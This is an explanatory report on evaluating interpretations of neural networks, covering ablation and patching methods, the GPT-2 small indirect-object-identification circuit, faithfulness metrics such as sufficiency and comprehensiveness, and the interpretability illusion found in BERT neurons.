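# Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of interpretations of neural networks, and the interpretability illusion

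## Background: explaining a network by its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of a neural network by examining the computation inside it. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every number in it, but the numbers are unlabelled, and a language model has millions or billions of them. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

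The work yields explanations such as "this neuron responds to questions about songs" or "these 26 parts of the model carry out this task". Such an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described one way this happens and called it an "interpretability illusion". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for explanations of the second kind. An explanation is faithful if the named parts can do the task about as well as the whole model, complete if they include everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if none of them are superfluous. The paper's worked example has since become a standard test case, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts its task among the most studied in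 the field.

### Activations, neurons and directions

When a network processes an input, each part produces a number or a list of numbers, called its activation. BERT, a language model from Google, represents a sentence in its final layer as a list of 768 numbers. Each position in that list is a neuron, so the value of neuron 221 varies from sentence to sentence.

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1 on some sentence, and a direction gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and every other neuron a weight of 0. The sentence then scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore use the same formula to score sentences on neurons and on arbitrary directions.

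Researchers study directions because single neurons are often a poor unit of analysis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible feature in common. They suggest that networks spread a concept over many neurons to fit in more concepts than there are neurons. If so, the meaningful unit may be a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

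### The parts of a transformer

BERT and nearly all other modern language models are transformers. The most important one for this report is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, and 124 million parameters (*The price of knowing how a network computes*, 2026). Part of its appeal is that it is far smaller than current models.

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small). Each layer then adds to these lists. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token the residual stream. The stream is the sum of the token's initial numbers and the outputs of all layers so far, and does no processing itself. Each layer "reads" from the stream (takes it as input) and "writes"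 to it (adds its output).

Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. An attention head moves information between tokens. Its output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position $j$. The shares for each $i$ add up to one. They depend on how well a list computed at position $i$, the query, matches a list computed at position $j$, the key. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head extracts from a token and in what form it adds the result at the new position. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a word, they mean that $A_{ij}$ is large for that word.

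The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on each token's list separately, so it moves no information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 has 12 heads followed by one MLP layer. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token.

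Every component adds its output to a shared total, the residual stream, so an early head's output remains available to all later layers unless something cancels it. We can therefore draw the model as a graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual version, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the stream.

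### Two kinds of explanation

The first kind of explanation describes what a single neuron or direction represents. The most common evidence for it is a list of top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset on which the neuron takes its highest values. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 164,246 sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora through BERT. The sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which one would naturally summarize as "neuron 221 detects song titles". To study neurons in InceptionV1 that they took to be curve detectors, Olah and colleagues also drew artificial curves at many angles and inspected the weights that feed the neurons.

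This kind of description covers what information an activation carries. Rai and colleagues point out that it does not explain how the model extracts that information or whether the model uses it. The second kind of explanation, the circuit, addresses these questions. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges in the model's computational graph that researchers propose carries out a particular behaviour. Olah and colleagues introduced the term for graphs whose nodes are meaningful directions. Wang and colleagues use whole attention heads as nodes, which is coarser but makes the claim easier to test, because a head is a definite part of the model that researchers can switch off.

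### The task and how to score it

Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generate such sentences from 15 templates, each in two versions that differ in which name comes first. They fill the templates with names from a list of 100 and with places and objects from short lists of common words. Each of these words is a single token, so that sentences from the same template line up token by token.

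They score the model mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. If the model gives "Mary" a logit of 17 and "John" a logit of 14, the difference is 3, so "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John" ($e^3 \approx 20$). A head that adds 1 to both logits leaves the difference at 3, while a head that adds 1 only to the logit for "Mary" raises it to 4. The measure therefore isolates the choice between the two names from the effect of components that make names in general more likely.

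Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name gets the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. Its mean probability is only 49 percent, because the model also assigns probability to continuations other than the two names, which the logit difference does not measure.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference over probability because it is easier to divide among components. Components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream, so one can credit each component with a share of it. Probabilities can't be divided this way, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They also warn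 that the logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell rather than because the right answer's rose. An intervention that damages the model can have that effect, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

### Switching parts off

To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it. They replace its activation with a value that carries no information about the input, run the rest of the model, and see how the output changes. For example, they might ablate head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero), which adds to the logit of "Mary" at the final word of the Mary-and-John sentence.

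Zero ablation sets the head's output to zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the head's average output as a fixed offset, so removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to Mary or John. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many other sentences. This removes information that varies between those sentences and keeps information they share. The average can still indicate that a name comes next, but no longer which name. However, the head may never produce this average on any real input. Rai and colleagues repeat an example in which a component's activations all lie on a circle, so their mean lies at the centre, where no activation ever falls.

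Resampling ablation avoids that problem by inserting the head's actual output on one other sentence, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The result depends on the sentence chosen, so researchers average over many.

The choice of reference sentences matters as much as the choice of ablation method. Wang and colleagues use mean ablation, averaging over sentences like the Alice, Bob and Carol one, which fill the usual templates with three unrelated names. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so that repetition would survive the averaging, and a supposedly ablated head could still pass it on to the rest of the model. Sentences with three different names have no repetition and no single right answer. Wang and colleagues also compute a separate average for each template, since the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another. The averages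 therefore preserve the sentence's grammar while removing the information the task depends on.

These reference sentences also let one run a circuit by itself, by feeding in an IOI sentence, mean-ablating every head outside the circuit, and reading the logits.

Activation patching is more general than resampling ablation. It means running the model on one input while inserting an activation recorded on another. In resampling ablation, the inserted activation lacks the relevant information, but one can also insert an activation that supports a different answer. Wang and colleagues did this with four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They recorded the heads' outputs on sentences in which the two names had swapped roles in the second clause, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and inserted these outputs into runs on the original sentences. Changing only these four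 outputs moved the mean logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher than the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had been lower.

Patching can also run in the opposite direction. Inserting an activation from a corrupted sentence into a normal run shows whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while inserting one from a normal sentence into a corrupted run shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if a behaviour needs two heads at once, corrupting either head breaks it, but restoring only one head does not bring it back.

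### The circuit for indirect object identification

A person could solve the task in three steps: find all the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, with 26 of its 144 attention heads. They found the heads by working backwards from the output. First they looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those, and so on towards the input. For this they used path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the inserted activation reaches only chosen later components. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

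| Class | Heads | Where it acts in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | "went", the word after the first "John" | Records there that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | the second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and marks the name as a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | Attends to "went" and marks the repeat by way of the Previous Token Heads |
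| S-Inhibition | 4 | the final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and lowers the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | the final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | the final "to" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | the final "to" | Copies the right name if the Name Movers are out of action |

The Name Movers copy whatever name they attend to, and on average they give 59 percent of their attention to the right name. In simulations of a Name Mover attending fully to one name, that name was among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

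The four heads from the patching experiment form the S-Inhibition class (S stands for subject, here "John"), which steers the Name Movers to "Mary". Their output changes the Name Movers' queries in a way that reduces their attention to "John". It carries both the name to avoid and the position where that name first occurred, and further patching separated the two. Replacing "John" with a random name while leaving the position intact lowered the logit difference only to 2.45, while reversing the position and leaving the name intact lowered it to −0.99. The circuit therefore excludes the repeated name largely by its position in the sentence.

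Other parts of the account are less complete. The authors speculate that the model has heads that push against the right answer because hedging reduces the penalty for confident mistakes in training. They also write that they did not have time for some of the checks that would confirm the roles of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. The circuit includes only attention heads, and all 12 MLP layers keep running whenever the authors test it, although the task depends on them. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first does little harm, but ablating all 11 together reduces the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads have therefore been shown to perform the task only with every MLP layer still in place.

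Larger models may work differently, and Mueller and colleagues caution that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from models trained on more data. The circuit is still used because so many people have examined it. For example, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compare circuits found by automated search with its 26 manually identified heads.

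## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. For example, someone who reads the top-activating sentences for BERT's neuron 221 may well find the label "detects song titles" convincing, whether or not it is true of BERT.

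An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose developers train a second network to write a one-sentence justification for each of a classifier's decisions by imitating justifications written by people. The sentences will read well because they resemble human ones, but nothing in the training requires them to describe how the classifier reached its decision.

An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Some text classifiers consist of a selector, which picks out words from the input, and a predictor, which predicts the class from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the selector could determine the class itself and encode it in its selection, for instance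 by picking commas for one class and full stops for another. A highlighted comma would then be exactly what the predictor used, but it wouldn't help a reader understand why the text was classified that way.

To see whether such a code was possible, they trained a separate network to guess three models' decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On a news dataset where random guessing scores 25 percent, it scored between 35 and 42 percent. The positions therefore carry some information about the decisions, though this doesn't prove that the predictors use it.

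Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an invented case in which the explanation looks sensible. A reviewer liked a film about the history of Iran but was "disappointed" that it was short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes on only "disappointed", the kind of word that people highlight. The predictor did use only "disappointed", yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the answer. The highlight correctly shows which word the predictor used but hides the selector's reliance on "Iran", which is why they call the usual requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete".

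### Why human approval is the wrong test

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that looks absurd gives the judge a reason for doubt, but the judge may mistake a convincing one for the real basis of the prediction, with legal consequences for the defendant.

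They argue that human approval should therefore play no part in measuring faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with words that human annotators marked as important has the same flaw, because the marks reflect how a person would decide. An explanation also has to work when the model is wrong, and a person's reasons for the right answer don't show how the model reached a wrong one.

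Better user performance with an explanation doesn't show that the explanation is faithful either. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the highlights that look more sensible and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg's last recommendation is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Much of the earlier work treated it as all or nothing and refuted methods by counterexample. They expect every method to fail that test, because an explanation approximates the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. A method might still be faithful enough for movie reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for another. They leave open how to decide when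 a method is faithful enough.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two graded scores, which build on earlier deletion tests, come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class on the input $x$, let $r$ be the words that an explanation highlights, and let $x \setminus r$ be the input without them. Then

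$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning that the highlighted words alone nearly preserve the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing those words weakens the prediction. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the words that were supposed to explain the prediction made the model more confident in it.

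Suppose a model classifies "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful and I loved it" as positive with probability 0.9, and an explanation highlights "wonderful" and "loved". Given only these two words, the model's probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. Given the review without them, it is 0.3, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The explanation does well on both.

Now suppose it highlights only "wonderful". That word alone yields a probability of 0.8, for a still-good sufficiency of 0.1. But deleting it leaves "loved" in place, so the probability drops only to 0.8 and comprehensiveness is a poor 0.1. The word is enough for the prediction but not necessary, so one score can't replace the other. Wang and colleagues test circuits with the same two operations, keeping only the chosen model components or removing them.

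Many methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues highlighted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and averaged the results. They compared attention weights with LIME, a method that runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Attention weights agreed better with the human highlights on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On movie reviews, attention scored 0.417 and LIME 0.280 on agreement with people, while LIME scored 0.187 and attention 0.129 on comprehensiveness. The more plausible method can therefore differ from the one that measures as more faithful, although comprehensiveness may favour LIME because both are based on altering inputs.

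### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting words creates texts that no one would write, such as "Wonderful loved", and a model trained on reviews may respond to them oddly. The usual objection, which Sara Hooker and colleagues put most concretely, is that we then can't tell whether the model's confidence fell because it lost information or because the input was strange.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a stronger form. They say the cause of the drop is clear for any one trained model, because only the words changed, but they question what determines the model's response. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then test a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's placeholder for a missing word. The training data never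 contained the placeholder, so the model's output for it depends largely on its random starting weights and its designers' settings. Every importance score we compute depends on that output, but readers expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how far this weakness can distort a score. They added a detector that recognises whether an input is an ordinary text, a set of highlighted words, or a text with its highlighted words removed. Ordinary texts go to the original model, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. The system outputs full confidence in the predicted class when given only the highlighted words, and none when given the text without them. On movie reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random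 highlights reached 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the detector. Ordinary models contain no such detector, but the result proves that a model's behaviour on real texts does not determine how its explanations score.

To avoid testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, Hooker and colleagues remove the supposedly important features from both the training and test data, train a new model, and measure how much worse it performs. Hsia and colleagues object that the new model is not the one we wanted to explain. The method also evaluates large sets of explanations together, so it can't assess a single one.

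Hase and colleagues instead train the model from the start on both intact texts and copies that keep a random 5 to 50 percent of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, they also tried many random highlights for each text and kept the best. The comprehensiveness of these highlights was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the specially trained ones. They attribute such differences to the unfamiliar inputs, but part of the fall could also occur because a model trained on incomplete texts may have learned not to depend on any particular word. The method is also available only to those who control the training.

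A milder option is to use scores that can erase part of a word instead of removing it completely. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes "soft" versions of the two scores, which blank out some of the numbers that represent each word. A word with importance 0.8 keeps each of its numbers with probability 0.8 for soft sufficiency and 0.2 for soft comprehensiveness. However, partly erased words may also never have appeared in the model's training.

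### Definitions and criteria from 2026

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this objection into the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a chosen set of interventions, such as replacing words with a placeholder, and impose two conditions. The first is agreement. Let $\Delta \ell$ be the change in the output's logit when we carry out an intervention, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ the change that the explanation implies, calculated without running the altered model. Agreement requires

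$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

for a stated tolerance $\xi$. If an explanation credits "wonderful" with 2 logits, removing the word should lower the logit by about 2. A drop of 1.9 passes with a tolerance of 0.2, and a drop of 0.5 fails even if "wonderful" is still the most important word in the review. This is stricter than the ERASER scores, which depend only on which words an explanation highlights and not on how much it credits to each.

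The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered the altered states. Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition for missing words because it learned by filling in masked text. For changes to internal activations, they count an edit as valid if it stays within the range of values observed in training. Resampling ablation, which inserts a real activation, is therefore more plausibly valid than zero ablation. On a strict reading, though, most circuit experiments would fail this condition, since nobody trained GPT-2 small to work with activations from another sentence.

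Madsen and colleagues also distinguish causal faithfulness, which concerns the numbers in an explanation, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns its words. An internal variable labelled "sports" may affect the output by exactly the predicted amount and still carry hidden information about gender. They would call that explanation causally but not semantically faithful, because the label is incomplete. The label on neuron 221 raises doubts about semantic faithfulness.

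In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make faithfulness one of five criteria for explanations of a model's internal parts:

| Criterion | Question | One proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects across inputs |
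| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of inputs on which ablating them has a clear effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Similarity of results from different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost without them, and kept with them alone |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | Gain in accuracy when people predict the model's output |

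These terms don't match those of Wang and colleagues, who test a circuit's faithfulness by running it on its own. Here, that test falls under causal validity.

Stability measures whether repeated runs of the same method agree, which the older scores don't check. Two runs might highlight different parts, and each result could still pass a deletion test. Specificity, which is part of causal validity, helps rule out parts that matter to everything the model does. It is the effect of an ablation on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If ablating a head lowers the score by 3 points on the target task and by 1 point on each of two other tasks, specificity is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6.

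The fifth criterion involves people again, despite Jacovi and Goldberg's warning. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much better people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation. This test is more demanding than asking whether people like the explanation, but the system that highlights punctuation could still pass it. On a yes-or-no question, a person who knew the right answer could work out the model's answer from the type of highlight alone. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the other four, and the survey recommends reporting all five. The survey acknowledges that its formulas are not the only correct ones and that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.

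### Why every measure is a proxy

All these tests compare an explanation with a model's behaviour, usually after some intervention. They can't compare it with the model's true reasoning, because nobody has an independent account of that reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which studies the reasoning language models write out before they answer, concludes from this that existing metrics are proxies. Access to every number inside a network does not solve the problem, because the numbers describe the whole computation and the dispute is over which shorter description of it is right.

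Inferring a model's reasoning from its behaviour requires assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three behind the tests in use, without endorsing them. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This fails for ordinary computer programs, since two of them can sort a list identically by different procedures. The second is that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. The third, which deletion tests rely on, is that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is plainly false of the words in "not bad".

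The proxies also disagree with one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a model with four input features and a score of 20 when all are present. Keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, and keeping only 3 and 4 leaves 6, so sufficiency favours the first pair. Removing 2 and 3 lowers the score by 15, and removing 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, so comprehensiveness favours the second. A third measure, infidelity, compares the changes in score that an explanation predicts with the changes observed. When features are removed one at a time, infidelity favours a third explanation, which ranks features 1 and 2 highest and scores worst of the three on both other measures.

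Shanklin and colleagues don't regard this as measurement error. A highlight can mean either that the prediction depends on the highlighted words or that those words are enough to produce it, and requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't settle which. They think one has to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a measure.

Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the rejection. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo gives each of the first two factors 2 points, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the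 score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice is faithful if "principal reason" means a factor with a large share of the score, but much less so if it means a factor whose correction would help the applicant most. The regulations do not specify which share of a joint effect makes a reason "principal".

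## The interpretability illusion in BERT

The label "detects song titles" for neuron 221 is based on a single dataset. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same model on Wikipedia passages, the neuron's top-activating examples had nothing to do with songs. They were about Everton football club opening talks over a new stadium on 16 June 2006, an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940, and Queen's manager announcing a record contract on 20 August 2010. Someone who saw only these sentences would conclude that the neuron detects historical events, or sentences that begin with a date. In sentences from novels, the top examples were about one character pulling a document out of a briefcase, another taking a business card from a pocket, and a third taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

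Each list suggests a clear label, but the three labels have nothing in common. A researcher who looked at only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt the result. The song questions, for example, do share a pattern, but it is a mistake to treat that pattern as a property of the neuron.

### How the study worked

The four datasets contained 624,712 sentences. Besides the Quora questions, they included 58,645 Wikipedia passages compiled for a question-answering task, 203,736 sentences from a random sample of English Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. The model was BERT-base, which has 12 layers, with no additional training. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every text, and researchers often use the marker's final-layer activation as a summary of the sentence. This activation supplied the 768 numbers that represent each sentence as a point in 768-dimensional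 space.

Each list of top-activating examples contained ten sentences from one dataset. The authors made these lists for neurons and for random directions, and they also made lists of ten random sentences for comparison.

Two annotators examined each list and recorded whether the sentences shared a pattern, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length. A pattern had to fit at least three of the ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a list came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Otherwise, annotators who expected neurons to be meaningful might have searched harder for patterns in the top-activating lists.

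| Type of list | Lists | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Split | Sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns depended heavily on the dataset. They included programming and relationship advice in the Quora questions, population statistics and military conflict in the Wikipedia passages, and flirtation and quoted speech in the novels. Merging patterns that meant the same thing left an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

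These are small numbers, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study gives no confidence intervals. Standard 95 percent intervals are 61 to 91 percent for the neurons (20 of 25 lists) and 5 to 31 percent for the random sentences (4 of 29). These intervals don't overlap, so the difference holds despite the small samples. The novels are a partial exception to the overall result. Both annotators saw a pattern in only 5 of the 12 neuron and direction lists from that dataset, compared with 42 of 46 from the other three.

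The average of 2.5 patterns is harder to check. The published counts add up to 25 neuron lists, or one per neuron, but comparing datasets requires several lists for each neuron. The six annotators' totals add up to 204 annotations, 30 more than if each of the 87 lists had been annotated twice. The average may therefore include lists that are not in the main results.

### Why the random directions matter

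Sentence lists for random directions in BERT's space contained patterns about as often as the neurons' lists, and the patterns covered about as many sentences. Each random direction mixes all 768 neurons with arbitrary weights, and there is no reason to think that training gave that particular mixture a meaning. The choice of direction therefore hardly matters to whether patterns appear. If the neurons had been compared only with random sentences, the result would have looked like good evidence that they are meaningful, since 80 percent of the neurons' lists contained patterns, against 14 percent of the random lists. But that comparison shows only that sorting sentences along some direction brings similar ones together.

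When the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly have something obvious in common, that is no evidence that the neuron is one of the model's units of meaning, because an arbitrary direction would probably have produced an equally convincing list. Later studies apply the same kind of control to whole networks with random weights.

The control shows that we can't infer from seeing a pattern that a neuron detects it, but it does not prove that neurons are meaningless. With only 25 and 33 lists, it could miss a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. And if BERT represents concepts along many directions that don't line up with neurons, as Olah and colleagues suggested for image classifiers, both a neuron and a random direction will partly overlap with several of these concepts.

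### How one direction can pick out unrelated sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets. They trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's dataset from its 768 numbers, and it was highly accurate. Quora questions, Wikipedia passages and novels therefore lie in largely separate regions of BERT's space. The sentences at the far edge of one region need not resemble those at the far edge of another, even if both have high values on the same neuron.

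A made-up example with two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose a dataset of questions contains two about songs and two about recipes, and an encyclopedia contains two sentences about battles and two about rivers. Their scores along two different directions are as follows:

| Dataset | Sentence | Coordinates | Score along (0.6, 0.8) | Score along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Song A | (6, 1) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
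| Questions | Song B | (6, 0) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Questions | Recipe A | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Questions | Recipe B | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Encyclopedia | Battle A | (1, 5) | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Battle B | (0, 5) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Encyclopedia | River A | (1, 3) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Encyclopedia | River B | (0, 3) | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Along (0.6, 0.8), the top two questions are both about songs and the top two encyclopedia sentences are both about battles. We might call this a "song direction" or a "battle direction", depending on which dataset we used. The other direction, (0.8, 0.6), gives the same top two in each dataset, so neither direction has a special connection with songs or battles. Both point towards the side of the space where those sentences lie.

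Merging the datasets does not solve the problem. Along (0.6, 0.8), the top two sentences overall are Battle A and Song A, which share no pattern. Along (0.8, 0.6), the top two are the two songs, which leaves out the battles. The same can happen in BERT. For each neuron, the authors compared the range of the ten highest values in one dataset with the range in another, and only 38 percent of these pairs of ranges overlapped. Where two ranges don't overlap, a merged top ten would contain sentences from only one of the two datasets.

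### Why the lists look consistent

Separate regions explain why the lists disagree. Each list in the example still has a pattern because similar sentences lie close together, a property Bolukbasi and colleagues call local semantic coherence. If Song B and Recipe B swapped places, the top two questions would be a song and a recipe, and a reader would have no clear pattern to label. The top sentences along a direction come from a neighbourhood at the edge of the dataset, and the reader notices what they have in common.

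To test this, they measured how far a top-ten list resembles a single neighbourhood. They took the dot product, a measure of similarity, between every pair of sentences in the list, and made a histogram of the results, $h_{\text{top}}$. They then took the dot products between each of the ten sentences and its own ten nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space, which gave a second histogram, $h_{\text{near}}$. The locality score is the overlap of the two:

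$$L = \frac{\sum_i \min\big(h_{\text{top}}(i),\, h_{\text{near}}(i)\big)}{\sum_i \max\big(h_{\text{top}}(i),\, h_{\text{near}}(i)\big)}$$

where $i$ runs over the bins. If the bins of one histogram contain 2, 5 and 3 values and those of the other contain 0, 3 and 7, then $L$ = (0 + 3 + 3) / (2 + 5 + 7) ≈ 0.43. A score of 1 would mean that the top sentences are as similar to one another as they are to their nearest neighbours.

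The mean score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 for those in which they had not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p$ = 0.0004). *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* concludes that the patterns come "primarily" from local geometry, but these results are too weak to support that claim. A score of 0.026 is far from 1, so most of the lists were not compact neighbourhoods. The group without patterns was also small, since both annotators saw a pattern in all but 11 of the 58 lists for neurons and directions. Within individual datasets, the difference was clear for Quora and the novels but not for the two Wikipedia datasets ($p$ = 0.09 and 0.06). Local coherence probably contributes to the illusion, but the test doesn't establish how much.

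In the Quora data, a few unusual sentences, far from all the others, appear in the top ten of many neurons. The most distant 1 percent of sentences fill 48 percent of the places in the top-ten lists. A question about a word in a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and a request for songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher appears for 40. Questions about songs, with titles in quotation marks, therefore appear in the top ten of many neurons besides 221. Outliers do not fully explain the illusion, however, because the authors still found it after removing the most distant 10 percent of sentences.

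The annotators are another source of error. One of them recorded 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6, which suggests that some patterns came more from the annotator than from the sentences. But an annotator who sees patterns too readily should also see them in random lists, and both annotators found patterns in only 14 percent of the random lists. This tendency can therefore explain only a few of the patterns found in the neurons' lists.

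### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

BERT's directions may still carry information about meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways the model might represent a concept such as mathematics.

If mathematics is a global concept, there is a direction along which sentences about it become more common wherever in the space we start. If it is a dataset-level concept, they become more common along the direction only within the region that one dataset occupies. This might happen in the Quora questions, for example, but not in the novels. If it is a local concept, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to steadily more of them. The song questions in the two-dimensional example form such a cluster.

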